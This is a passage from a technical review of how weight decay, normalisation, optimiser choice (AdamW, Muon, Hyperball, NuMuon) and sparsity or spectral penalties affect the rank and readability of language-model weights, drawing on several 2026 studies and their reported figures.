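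Liu, Zheng and colleagues (August 2026) ran a more precise test in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a Llama model with 124 million parameters on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using AdamW with λ = 0.1, and recorded its effective learning rate at every step. They then trained a second model from the same starting weights, with the same data order but no decay, and adjusted its learning rate so that its effective learning rate matched the recorded values. Because its weights grew, the learning rate had to rise to about 0.04, more than 20 times the usual peak of 0.0018. The two smoothed loss curves differed by 0.0048 on average, which is less than the change in loss from changing only the random seed for the starting weights (0.011) or the order of the data (0.016).

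The curves also stayed close in the reverse test, where the run without decay was the target and the run with λ = 0.1 adapted its learning rate. This makes it hard to argue that decay has a separate, sizeable effect on the loss in this model.

Transformers aren't exactly scale invariant, so exact scale invariance can't be the reason. Liu and colleagues even found that fixing the RMSNorm gains, which brings the model closer to scale invariance, made the match worse. In a related experiment that prescribed the norms directly, the average error was 0.0023 in the standard model, 0.0052 after they removed the normalisation of queries and keys, and 0.018 after they also fixed the gains. A learned gain in front of a matrix can shrink as the matrix grows, leaving their combined effect unchanged. This is one plausible reason, but the researchers leave the mechanism open.

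Liu and colleagues limit their claim because two models with the same loss at every step can still differ in their parameters, internal representations or performance on later tasks. The experiment identifies runs whose weights are worth comparing, but it doesn't show whether or how those weights differ.

### Fixing the norm outright

Hyperball, the method that Wen and colleagues propose, dispenses with weight decay for the matrices inside a transformer's attention and feed-forward layers. It records each matrix's starting norm R and then applies

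W ← R · normalise(W − ηR · normalise(u))

where "normalise" divides a matrix by its norm and u is the update from any optimiser, such as Adam or Muon. The norm never changes, and η directly sets how far the matrix can turn in a step.

On models with 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would have needed 20 to 30 per cent more text to reach the loss of Muon with Hyperball. Muon with ordinary weight decay had an advantage of only about 10 per cent over AdamW. The best learning rate also varied less between model sizes with Hyperball. Across depths from 4 to 512 layers, it changed by a factor of about 1.4, compared with about 3 for AdamW and 4 for Muon with weight decay.

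The gain from using Hyperball instead of weight decay varies by optimiser. On a public benchmark that counts training steps to a target loss, Adam needed 4,875 steps with Hyperball and 5,625 with weight decay, while Muon needed 3,325 with either.

Hyperball keeps the sum of squared weights in each matrix constant, so a penalty on that sum would also be constant and couldn't affect training. The models still do as well or better, which suggests that decay doesn't help these matrices by penalising large weights. Liu and colleagues add that Hyperball's own benefit comes mostly from the effective learning rates it produces. When they adapted the learning rate of Muon with decay so that its effective learning rates followed those of Muon with Hyperball, the losses differed by only 0.0012 on average after an initial adjustment period.

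A single norm per matrix may be too coarse, though. Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* that normalisation makes a matrix's overall scale irrelevant, but not the relative scales of its rows and columns. Their method also fixes the norm, but multiplies each row and column by a gain that the network learns at a separate rate. In their experiments, fixing the norm improved the best loss of both Adam and Muon, and adding the gains improved it further. Because rescaling rows can change the stable rank considerably, anyone comparing matrices trained with this method should compute the spectrum both with and without the gains.

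### What happens when the learning rate falls

The equilibrium norm is proportional to √η, so the weights start to shrink when a schedule lowers η while λ stays fixed. If η drops to a quarter of its value, the equilibrium norm halves. The turning rate also halves, although the schedule was meant to cut the step size to a quarter. Gradients grow as the weights shrink. Wen and colleagues found that norms in the query, key and value matrices of a 1.2-billion-parameter model rose during warmup and fell during cosine decay, while gradients increased late in training.

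In 2025, Defazio proposed a correction called AdamC, which lowers λ in proportion to the learning rate. This keeps η/λ constant, and with it the equilibrium norm. The shrinkage per step becomes proportional to η², and a fourfold cut in η reduces the turning rate fourfold, as intended. Defazio derived this for layers directly before a normalisation layer but applied it to every linear layer of a Llama-style model except the output layer. Weight and gradient norms became more stable.

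Chou extended the correction to Scion, a family of optimisers related to Muon, and obtained similarly stable norms. A language model with 124 million parameters reached a validation loss of 2.838 with the correction and 2.846 without it. Changing the random seed made a larger difference in Liu and colleagues' model of the same size. For vision transformers trained for 300 epochs, AdamC reached 79.70 per cent accuracy and AdamW 79.73. The late shrinkage seems to have little effect on accuracy, at least at this scale.

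A fall in the norm, the largest singular value or the noise edge near the end of a run may come from the schedule alone, which is another reason to prefer the stable rank as a measurement. The correction lets more of the random starting weights survive. Under cosine decay to zero with the same initial λ, it reduces the exponent of the survival factor by a quarter, so a run that would have kept 22 per cent of its starting matrix keeps 32 per cent.

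### Which matrices can still lose rank through a penalty

Most transformers apply normalisation before each block of layers, not after it, so few of their matrices are exactly scale-invariant. Some models add QK-Norm, which normalises queries and keys just before their dot product. The table shows the effect of doubling all the weights in a group of matrices while keeping all other weights the same.

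| Matrices | Effect of doubling them | Can a penalty on their scale act? |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key, with QK-Norm | None | No |
| Query and key, without QK-Norm | Attention scores become four times as large | Yes |
| Value and output | The head adds four times as much to the model's vectors | Yes |
| Gated feed-forward layers | The output changes by a factor that depends on the input | Yes |
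| Final output layer | The scores for the next token double, so predictions become more confident | Yes |

The nuclear-norm argument from the previous section applies only when the scale of the matrix product affects the loss. At a penalised minimum, the reduction in loss from a larger product must balance the pull of weight decay towards a smaller one. If scale does not affect the loss, nothing opposes the decay except at zero. The argument therefore covers the value-output product in the usual design and the query-key product without QK-Norm, but not the query-key product with QK-Norm. Even where the argument applies, a learned gain in front of the matrices can take over some of their scale and weaken the penalty, especially if the gain itself has no decay.

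Hyperball doesn't remove the connection between norm and rank in these products either. Fixing the norms of two factors still limits the sum of the singular values of their product, by the inequality used there. A network that needs a large product may therefore have to concentrate it in fewer patterns.

Decay can also lower the rank of a scale-invariant matrix without acting as a penalty, because it makes the random initialisation and old minibatch updates fade faster. This fading depends on ηλ and the length of training, whether or not scale affects the loss. A drop in rank at higher λ is therefore consistent with either a penalty or faster fading.

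Liu and colleagues' matched runs offer a way to separate the two. If the network were exactly scale-invariant, matched runs with and without decay would have the same weights up to a constant factor, because AdamW's steps would turn each matrix along the same path. The weights would therefore have the same stable ranks and the same correlation with the starting weights. If the penalty matters, the value-output products should have lower rank in the run with decay, even while the two runs have similar losses.

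## Choosing the optimiser

The optimiser determines which patterns in a weight matrix change at each step, while weight decay and normalisation largely determine how far the matrix rotates. Given the same gradient, SGD, Adam and Muon can strengthen quite different patterns, although part of this difference cancels out over a long training run.

### One gradient under three rules

Suppose a 3×3 gradient has patterns of strength 10, 1 and 0.1. SGD keeps these proportions, so the first pattern grows a hundred times as fast as the third. Muon sets all three strengths to one. (PyTorch's default approximation gives about 0.70, 0.71 and 0.70.)

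Adam's result depends on the coordinate axes. If each pattern connects one input coordinate to one output coordinate, the gradient is diagonal. Adam's first step replaces each nonzero entry with its sign, so all three strengths become one, as in Muon. But suppose the patterns mix the coordinates, with the strongest pointing along (1, −2, −2). The gradient then has rows

(1.6, −2.4, −1.8), (−2.4, 4.6, 4.2) and (−1.8, 4.2, 4.9)

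Suppose a gradient is the sum of three patterns with strengths 10, 1 and 0.1, and the strongest pattern alone determines the sign of every entry. Adam's first update depends almost entirely on those signs, so it is a single pattern.

| Rule | Strengths if the patterns lie along the axes | Strengths if they mix the coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 10, 1, 0.1 | 10, 1, 0.1 |
| Adam, first step | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 0, 0 |
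| Muon, exact | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Strengthening weak patterns helps only if large steps along them reduce the loss. In *Spectral Allocation*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in language models by moving the weights along one pattern of the momentum at a time and finding the step size that most reduced the loss on a separate batch. The best step was smallest for the strongest pattern and several times larger for most of the others. SGD instead takes its largest steps along the strongest patterns. Adam only partly corrects this, and Muon comes closer to the best step sizes by taking equal steps along all patterns.

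The researchers then kept Muon's step for the strongest pattern and enlarged the others. Models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters trained this way reached Muon's final loss with 13.3 to 24.0 per cent fewer tokens. This helps explain why Muon trains faster, but the researchers measured updates, so the results don't show which patterns dominate the finished weights.

### The limits that weight decay sets

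With weight decay, Muon can't make any pattern arbitrarily strong. If the largest singular value of W is at most 1/λ, then after one step it is at most

(1 − ηλ)/λ + η = 1/λ

because the update's own largest singular value is one. At λ = 0.1, the limit is 10. In implementations that rescale the update, the limit changes by the same factor.

AdamW with weight decay λ limits the size of each entry in a weight matrix to 1/λ once training settles, as described in the section on weight decay and rank. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites the same result. Plain SGD has no such limit, because its updates grow with the gradient.

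The two limits allow very different matrices. A 1,024×1,024 matrix with 10 in every entry satisfies AdamW's limit at λ = 0.1, yet it has a single pattern of strength 10,240. Under Muon's limit, a matrix's stable rank must be at least λ² times the sum of its squared weights, so a matrix needs more patterns to hold more total weight.

At ordinary settings, this minimum stable rank is low. If the entries have a typical size of 0.02, their squares sum to about 419 and the stable rank must be at least 4.2, far below the 256 of a random matrix. The minimum is therefore unlikely to explain large differences between AdamW and Muon unless weight decay is strong. The shape of the individual updates is a more direct explanation.

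### Spectra of trained weights

Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with about 50 million parameters for 15,000 steps, tuning the learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimiser. The AdamW model's weights had a few singular values far above the rest and a stable rank of 60.6, while the Muon model's had a more even spectrum and a stable rank of 139.9. The validation losses were close, at 3.51 for AdamW and 3.48 for Muon.

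The researchers then looked for a low-loss path between the two models. They first matched the models' neurons, attention heads and internal coordinates, then joined the models with two straight segments and trained the point where the segments met. Along this path the stable rank rose steadily from 60.6 through 100.3 at the midpoint to 139.9, while the loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55. Models with nearly the same loss can therefore have very different spectra. Paths between two models trained with the same optimiser kept roughly the same stable rank throughout.

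The matching procedure also folds the gains of normalisation layers into neighbouring matrices, which can change the stable rank of those matrices. The comparison between the two models is still useful, but comparing these values with those in other papers would be unwise.

Stupariu and Manolache (2026), in *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, found a similar difference outside language. They trained three networks to classify three-dimensional shapes given as sets of points. One, EGNN, is equivariant, meaning that rotating its input rotates its internal vectors in the same way. After a grid search over learning rate and weight decay, they trained four seeds per optimiser and analysed the spectrum of the run whose accuracy was closest to the average.

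Muon gave higher stable and effective ranks than Adam in most layers of all three networks, and in every layer of EGNN. Muon also improved accuracy, from 76.9 to 82.1 per cent for EGNN and by 2 to 3 points for the other two. However, the study does not show that higher rank caused the improvement. In further experiments on molecules, Muon did better than Adam on most targets in one dataset, about as well on a second and worse on a third.

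The heavy-tail exponent α is harder to compare between optimisers because the learning rate can also affect it. Martin examined 30 small digit classifiers trained with plain SGD at six learning rates from 0.01 to 0.32. At the highest rate, the first layer's average exponent was 2.00, the value he considers best. If AdamW and Muon were each tested at only one learning rate and gave different exponents, the difference could come from the learning rates rather than the update rules. Martin regards Muon as only a crude approximation to the optimiser his theory requires, because it evens out the update without identifying which patterns in the weights to keep.

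### How full-rank updates produce low-rank weights

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *NuMuon*. They trained a language model with 600 million parameters on 16.8 billion tokens and tracked the stable rank of its matrices, divided by the largest rank each could have. Under Muon, this ratio stayed high for a few hundred steps and then settled well below the maximum. Moonlight and Kimi K2, two much larger published models trained with Muon, also had low values. The researchers describe this as pronounced low-rank structure, which they find surprising because every Muon update has full rank.

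But Muon's stable rank was somewhat higher than AdamW's in that study's feed-forward matrices too, so the studies agree that Muon's is higher and differ mainly in the baseline they use. The maximum possible rank is a high baseline that even a random matrix doesn't reach. The normalised stable rank of random weights is about 0.25 for a square matrix and 0.40 for one with three times as many rows as columns. A low value is evidence of learned structure only if it is clearly below these values.

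Full-rank updates can add up to a change in the weights with low stable rank. Suppose a matrix has 1,024 fixed patterns and each Muon step changes every one of them by η. Ten patterns always move in the same direction, while the other 1,014 move up or down at random. After 10,000 steps, the ten have strength 10,000η, while the random moves have mostly cancelled, leaving the others at around 100η. The accumulated change has a stable rank of about 10.1, although each update had a stable rank of 1,024.

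Now suppose the gradient of each of those ten patterns is half as strong as the one before. SGD would keep these proportions, so the stable rank would be only 1.33 even without noise. Muon can therefore produce weights that are far from full rank but still use more patterns than another optimiser's would.

#### Limiting the rank of the updates

Dolatabadi and colleagues also changed the rank of the updates directly. Their optimiser, NuMuon, limits the sum of an update's singular values as well as the largest one. The best update under these limits includes the strongest patterns first. For the gradient with strengths 10, 1 and 0.1 and a limit of two on the sum, the update has strengths 1, 1 and 0. In tests with the 600-million-parameter model, lower limits on the sum led to lower stable rank in the trained weights. So the rank of the updates affects the rank of the weights, even though the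 two can differ greatly.

The next table shows how this affected compression. It gives the perplexity of models with 1.8 billion parameters before and after three SVD-based methods compressed them by 40 per cent. Lower perplexity is better.

| Compression | AdamW | Muon | NuMuon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.75 | 15.39 | 17.56 |
| ASVD | 718.71 | 1,443.55 | 20.56 |
| SVD-LLM | 27.94 | 26.39 | 19.18 |
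| Dobi-SVD | 28.83 | 20.44 | 18.63 |

Muon gave the best model before compression and NuMuon the best after it. Ordinary Muon models compressed worse than AdamW models with SVD-LLM, which raised perplexity by 71 per cent for Muon and 49 per cent for AdamW, but better with Dobi-SVD, which raised it by 33 and 54 per cent. Compression methods can therefore exploit Muon's low-rank structure, but it isn't concentrated enough to make compression safe.

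Restricting each update to very few patterns makes the model worse even before compression. When every update used only 5 per cent of the possible patterns, the smaller model's perplexity was 29.13, compared with 19.20 under Muon. With a fixed share of 25 per cent, perplexity was 21.85, and starting with a higher share before dropping to 25 per cent lowered it to about 20.

### Spectra of activations

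Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, measured activations instead of weights. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on web text and ViT-S, a small vision transformer, on photographs, tuning the learning rate and schedule separately for each optimiser. For each layer, they collected the output vectors for many inputs in a matrix and computed its effective rank from its squared singular values. The table gives averages over 12 layers.

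| Model | Optimiser | Effective rank | Share of squared strength in the top ten patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Adam | 11.12 | 86.3% |
| GPT-2 | Muon | 16.00 | 82.7% |
| ViT-S | SGD | 3.39 | 92.0% |
| ViT-S | Adam | 1.86 | 96.4% |
| ViT-S | Muon | 6.88 | 89.0% |

Activations in the models trained with Muon used more directions on average, although SGD gave a higher effective rank in layers 7 to 10 of ViT-S. The Muon models also performed better on average on corrupted images and misspelt text. When the researchers froze the vision models and trained only a new final layer for other tasks, Muon matched or beat the other optimisers in all eight comparisons.

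An effective rank of 1.86 means that one direction dominates the activations. That direction could be a large constant offset shared by all inputs, because the definition doesn't subtract the average activation vector. So the low rank doesn't necessarily mean that the network distinguishes only two things.

*Spectral Lens* compared language models at the same loss and found that the leading directions held more of the activation variance under Muon. Ruan and colleagues found the opposite in models compared after the same amount of training. The different stopping points or the treatment of the average vector could explain the disagreement, but nobody seems to have tested either explanation. So the evidence that Muon spreads out activations is weaker than it appears in the table.

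### Adam and the coordinate axes

These spectra don't show whether a pattern lies along a coordinate axis. An outlier feature is a coordinate of a model's internal vectors that is far larger than the others for most inputs. A dominant direction can be an outlier feature or spread evenly over all coordinates, and its singular value is the same either way.

Outlier features make it harder to store activations at low precision. If most values lie between −1 and 1 but one coordinate reaches 100, an 8-bit grid that covers the whole range has steps of about 0.8. Most values then round to −0.8, 0 or 0.8.

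Adam is a plausible cause of such features because it works on each coordinate separately. If we rotate a transformer's internal vectors and adjust every matrix that writes or reads them, the model still computes the same function. Under SGD or Muon, the updates to these matrices rotate in the same way, so the original and rotated models continue to compute the same function as they train, even with Muon's polynomial approximation. Under Adam, the two models come to compute different functions, as the example with three patterns showed.

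This argument proves that Adam can create structure tied to the axes, but not that it will create outlier features. In that example, the entries of Adam's update were all the same size, so none was an outlier. Some parts of the network, including the gains in normalisation layers, also act on each coordinate separately. Training with Muon usually still involves AdamW for the embeddings and gains, so replacing Adam in the hidden matrices alone may not remove outliers.

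The inverse participation ratio can test whether a few coordinates dominate a vector of activations. For a vector of 1,024 activations scaled to length one, the ratio is about 0.003 if the values look normally distributed and close to 1 if one coordinate dominates. Randomly rotating the vectors gives a suitable baseline. If the ratio falls sharply after the rotation, the structure was tied to the coordinate axes.

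#### Adam's β and ε

β₁ sets how long Adam averages gradients, and β₂ sets how long it averages their squares. β₁ changes the size of single noisy steps much more than it changes the noise that accumulates over many steps, as the turning rates in the previous section showed.

β₂ matters more for weights that rarely receive a gradient, such as those for a rare word. Suppose an entry's gradient has long been zero and is then nonzero once. With β₁ = 0.9, the entry moves by about 32η in total if β₂ is 0.999, but only about 6η if β₂ is 0.95. The size of the gradient makes no difference as long as it is well above ε.

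Raising ε makes Adam more like SGD. For the diagonal gradient with strengths 10, 1 and 0.1, the first update's strengths are all 1 if ε is tiny. At ε = 1 they are 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09. At ε = 100 they are in roughly the same proportions as SGD's, but the learning rate has to be much higher. A larger ε weakens Adam's dependence on the axes, but it also removes much of the boost Adam gives small gradients.

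These effects follow from the update rule for simple gradients. How much they change the spectrum of the trained weights is an empirical question, which one can answer by varying β₂ or ε alone and retuning the learning rate each time.

### Different solutions or different speeds

As Stupariu and Manolache note, Pascanu and colleagues argued in 2025 that optimisers differ in the kind of solution they find, not just in how fast they train. The opposite view is that a well-tuned AdamW run would reach much the same solution as a Muon run if it trained for longer. Savings in training tokens, like those Wu and colleagues measured, are consistent with both views.

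The evidence from the weights favours Pascanu and colleagues' view that optimisers differ in more than speed. The AdamW and Muon models had stable ranks of 60.6 and 139.9, respectively, although their losses differed by just 0.03. If speed were the only difference, an AdamW model should pass through the same spectra as a Muon model, only later. In Dolatabadi and colleagues' runs, however, AdamW's stable rank dropped sharply at the start and then stabilised, so there is little reason to expect longer training to raise it to Muon's level.

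Zhang and colleagues also constructed a theoretical example, a network with two hidden neurons, in which suitable decay settings restrict AdamW and Muon to separate sets of perfect solutions. Every path between the sets passes through a point with a loss of at least ½. In wider networks the two sets can overlap, and the low-loss path between the researchers' GPT-2-style models suggests that the separation is less sharp in large models.

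It is less certain that networks trained with Muon and Adam behave differently for reasons other than training speed. Ruan and colleagues proved that Muon gives a higher effective rank than Adam at equal loss, but only in a one-layer classifier with simplified optimisers. Their tests on real networks compared the optimisers at equal training budgets, so Muon's better results on corrupted and new data could come partly from having learned more in the same time.

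To separate the two explanations, one should compare the models both after the same number of tokens and when they first reach the same loss. Each optimiser needs its own, equally thorough search over learning rate and weight decay. Copying AdamW's settings would put Muon at a disadvantage, and even the same weight decay λ can have a different effect at a different learning rate. With λ = 0.1, a learning rate of 0.001 averages updates over about 10,000 steps, while a rate of 0.02 averages them over about 500. Weights trained by SGD with a low learning rate also stay more influenced by their starting values, which can be mistaken for a difference in what the model learned.

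The schedule should also be the same, or each optimiser should run with every schedule. Dolatabadi and colleagues used cosine decay for AdamW and warmup-stable-decay for Muon, so part of the difference in stable rank between the optimisers could come from the schedule. Batch size should be handled the same way, since it affects activation spectra more strongly under Muon. Each optimiser should also be run with several seeds to check whether a difference in spectrum is larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

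## Penalties designed to make weights easier to read

Weight decay can lower the rank of a matrix, but it was not designed to make weights readable. Other training methods are designed to produce a particular structure, such as few nonzero weights, short connections between neurons or few patterns. Several of them shrink each weight or pattern by a fixed amount at every step, whereas weight decay shrinks weights by a fixed fraction.

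The difference between L1 and L2 penalties matters most for small weights. Suppose two weights have best values of 1 and 0.1, and the loss is half the squared distance from those values. With λ = 0.15, an L2 penalty moves the weights to 0.87 and 0.087. An L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of absolute weights to the loss, moves them to 0.85 and 0. The large weight ends up at nearly the same value under both penalties, but only L1 sets the small one to exactly zero.

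Unlike rank, the sum of absolute weights depends on the coordinate axes. For example, rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees to (0.71, 0.71) raises the sum from 1 to about 1.41. An L1 penalty therefore favours patterns that involve few neurons, so single entries of the matrix become worth reading. But ordinary gradient steps rarely land on exactly zero, so unneeded weights hover around it and researchers still have to choose a cut-off for treating them as zero.

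### Transformers with almost all weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoided the cut-off problem by fixing the number of nonzero weights. They trained GPT-2-style models at OpenAI on Python code. After every AdamW step, their method keeps the largest entries of each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps usually falls steadily over the first half of training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight can return, but normally only if a single update makes it large enough to be kept. The method also limits activations, keeping the largest quarter at each point where a layer reads or writes.

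Two optimiser settings are unusual. The learning rate is divided by the square root of the number of nonzero weights, so sparser models take larger steps. Adam's ε is 0.1, which makes the updates more like SGD's when gradients are small.

#### Circuit size and its cost

A circuit is a part of a network that is sufficient for one behaviour. The researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons, attention channels, and the points where layers read or write) that kept the task loss at 0.15, or a typical probability of 86 per cent for the right answer. They froze every other node at its average activation. A circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights, or edges, between the remaining nodes.

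At equal pretraining loss, circuits in sparse models had about a sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models. Freezing only the circuit's nodes badly damaged performance, so the model needs them.

Counting edges gives sparse models an advantage, however. If 20 nodes feed 20 others, a dense matrix has 400 edges between them, while a sparse one may have only a few. Counting nodes is fairer, and Drori (2026) did this in a replication on short stories, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

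At a fixed total size, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but a higher pretraining loss, meaning they predicted text less well. Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant reduced both circuit size and loss. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so a longer run does not necessarily give cleaner weights.

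#### Reading circuits by hand

The researchers then interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so longer text dilutes the signal. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. This suggests that the full model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting new mistakes is much stronger evidence for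 a reading of the weights than plausibility alone.

The third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, was only partly readable. Some nodes also did not keep their meaning outside the task the researchers had found them for.

#### Small circuits that mislead

Drori showed that the search for circuits can itself produce misleading results. He made up a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95 per cent accurate, while the circuit for choosing the right pronoun had about 10. Some nodes also behaved differently once the rest of the network was removed. One was negative for female names in the circuit but positive for male names in the full model.

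Another test used sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun refers to the first. If the names have opposite genders, a circuit can also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name, but this fails when both names have the same gender. The full model got 81 per cent of the same-gender sentences right, but many runs of the search found a circuit that got nearly all of them wrong.

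Drori blames the search for circuits, not sparse training. He also set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average value, which gave smaller circuits but, he suspects, less faithful ones. His results therefore don't refute the interpretations of Gao and colleagues, who checked theirs with further interventions. But his results do show that a small circuit with a low task loss may not describe the model it came from.

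#### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without using circuits. They set a single feed-forward weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed short rules for these places, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

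To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this undid at least 75 per cent of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25 per cent. Rules that applied to more than half of all tokens didn't count. The table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights whose rules passed on text the language model had not seen.

| Model | One sample of text | Reliably across ten samples |
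|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories (Drori) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories (Drori) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two short-story models have the same architecture, so the gap between them is good evidence that sparsity makes weights easier to read. Part of the gap may arise because a single weight in a dense model has little effect, which makes any rule for it hard to verify. A group of weights in a dense model could still have a clear meaning.

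Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights failed the stricter test. Some may have a meaning that the rules couldn't express, since nearly all the rules used only two or three neighbouring tokens. The rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same. And a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count the zero weights as trivially interpretable, which lets them call the great majority of the weights explained, but the same would be true of a matrix of random numbers with 99 per cent of its entries set to zero.

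#### Existing dense models

Because sparse training is so inefficient, it would be useful to apply it to an existing model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps ("bridges") that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar intervention on a second task had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

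*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) changes the finished model instead. Each round removes the connections that matter least for one behaviour, then trains a small add-on to the weights so that the remaining connections reproduce the original outputs. The cut is kept only if accuracy and general language ability stay within set limits. The resulting circuits were smaller than those from the best standard search in 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. However, the connections run between whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, so the matrices inside these parts may not be any easier to read.

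### Short connections and separate blocks

A sparse matrix can still look disordered, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. An L1 penalty stays the same however one shuffles them. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave each neuron a position and made long connections more expensive. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, adds this penalty for the weights:

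λ Σ d·|w|, with d = A·|x − x′| + y

Here x and x′ are the positions of the two connected neurons, as fractions of the width of their layers, and y is the distance between layers. With A = 0 this is an ordinary L1 penalty. With A = 2 and y = 0.1, a connection across the full width adds 21 times as much to the penalty as an equally strong connection between neurons at the same position in their layers.

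Gradient descent changes weights but can't move neurons, so every 200 steps the method tries swapping important neurons with others in the same layer and keeps the swaps that shorten the connections. *Growing Brains* (2023), which extends the method to recurrent networks, explains that the swaps are necessary because a network that already performs well would otherwise keep its long connections.

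In one experiment, a network had to compute two formulas, each from its own pair of inputs. Modular training split the network into two blocks, one for each formula. With an L1 penalty alone, the network was fairly sparse but had no clear blocks, and its test loss was higher. Another network learned to combine reorderings of four objects. Only nine numbers in its input embeddings remained active, which matches the number predicted by the mathematical theory of reorderings. One of the nine had opposite signs for even and odd reorderings.

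The network trained on addition modulo 59 had three modules. Liu, Gan and Tegmark removed one at a time, and accuracy fell from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent. They compare the modules to voters in a majority vote. But losing one voter should often leave the result of a majority vote unchanged, so it seems more likely that each module supplies information the others lack.

With the penalty, accuracy at classifying handwritten digits fell slightly, from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent. Errors in predicting formulas rose more, in one case from 0.00012 to 0.0013. The networks were small, and most trained in minutes on a laptop processor. The published pictures make the weight matrices look cleaner than they are, because each weight is drawn as a line whose thickness shows its size, and the thinnest lines are invisible.

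### Subtracting from singular values

Two methods from 2026 penalise the sum of the singular values of every matrix they regularise, which ordinary weight decay does only for products.

Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, published in October, first let the optimiser take its step without decay, which gives a matrix Z. They then apply

W ← Z − ηλ·orth(Z)

where orth is the same operation as in Muon, so each singular value loses about ηλ per step. If ηλ = 0.001 and nothing else changes the matrix, singular values of 3, 1 and 0.2 become 2.9, 0.9 and 0.1 after 100 steps. Ordinary decay would give 2.71, 0.90 and 0.18. The effective rank falls from 2.07 to 1.92 in the first case and stays the same in the second.

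A language model with 257 million parameters ended with an effective rank 2.17 times lower at λ = 0.7 than at λ = 0, and a validation loss 1.10 per cent higher. When loss was allowed to rise by 4 per cent, a model with 500 million parameters could be compressed by a factor of 1.89 after spectral decay, compared with 1.14 after ordinary decay. Spectral decay also reduced memorisation of wrong labels. When 60 per cent of the labels in a small set of handwritten digits were replaced at random, it improved accuracy on correctly labelled images by up to 17.8 points over ordinary decay.

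The penalty worked better when applied from the start of training than when added later. When Andriianov and colleagues added it while fine-tuning a model that had been trained with ordinary weight decay, reaching the same rank raised the loss considerably more than when they used the penalty from the start. Their main experiments concern compression, speed and wrong labels, and don't test whether a person can read the remaining patterns.

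#### Low-Rank Decay

Li (2026), in *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers*, a preliminary draft from June, uses a similar rule:

W ← W − ηλ·(‖W‖/‖P‖)·P, with P = orth(W)

The factor ‖W‖/‖P‖ makes the subtraction smaller as the matrix shrinks, so that a small matrix doesn't change too sharply. Li wanted to influence scale-invariant matrices. Once a network has memorised its training examples and the gradients vanish, ordinary decay only rescales such a matrix, while subtraction also changes the proportions of its patterns.

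Li tested this on addition modulo 97, using 40 per cent of all pairs for training. With Low-Rank Decay, a small transformer exceeded 95 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs within 3,000 steps; with ordinary decay, it stayed below 50 per cent. The stable rank of the query and key matrices (also labelled "effective rank" in the draft) fell from about 35 to 3 within 500 steps, compared with about 25 under ordinary decay. A picture of the query-key product showed blocks.

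The evidence is thin. Li names several gaps, including no repeated runs with different seeds, no tests on other tasks and no demonstrated causal link between low rank and learning the rule. The baseline may also have been weak, because the strongest ordinary decay in the sweep was λ = 0.05, whereas Lee used λ = 1 on a similar task. The two methods also acted on different sets of weights, since ordinary decay included the embeddings and Low-Rank Decay did not.

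### Superposition

Fewer patterns can make a matrix harder to read if the network still has to store the same number of features (properties of the input that it represents). A network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

Take three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

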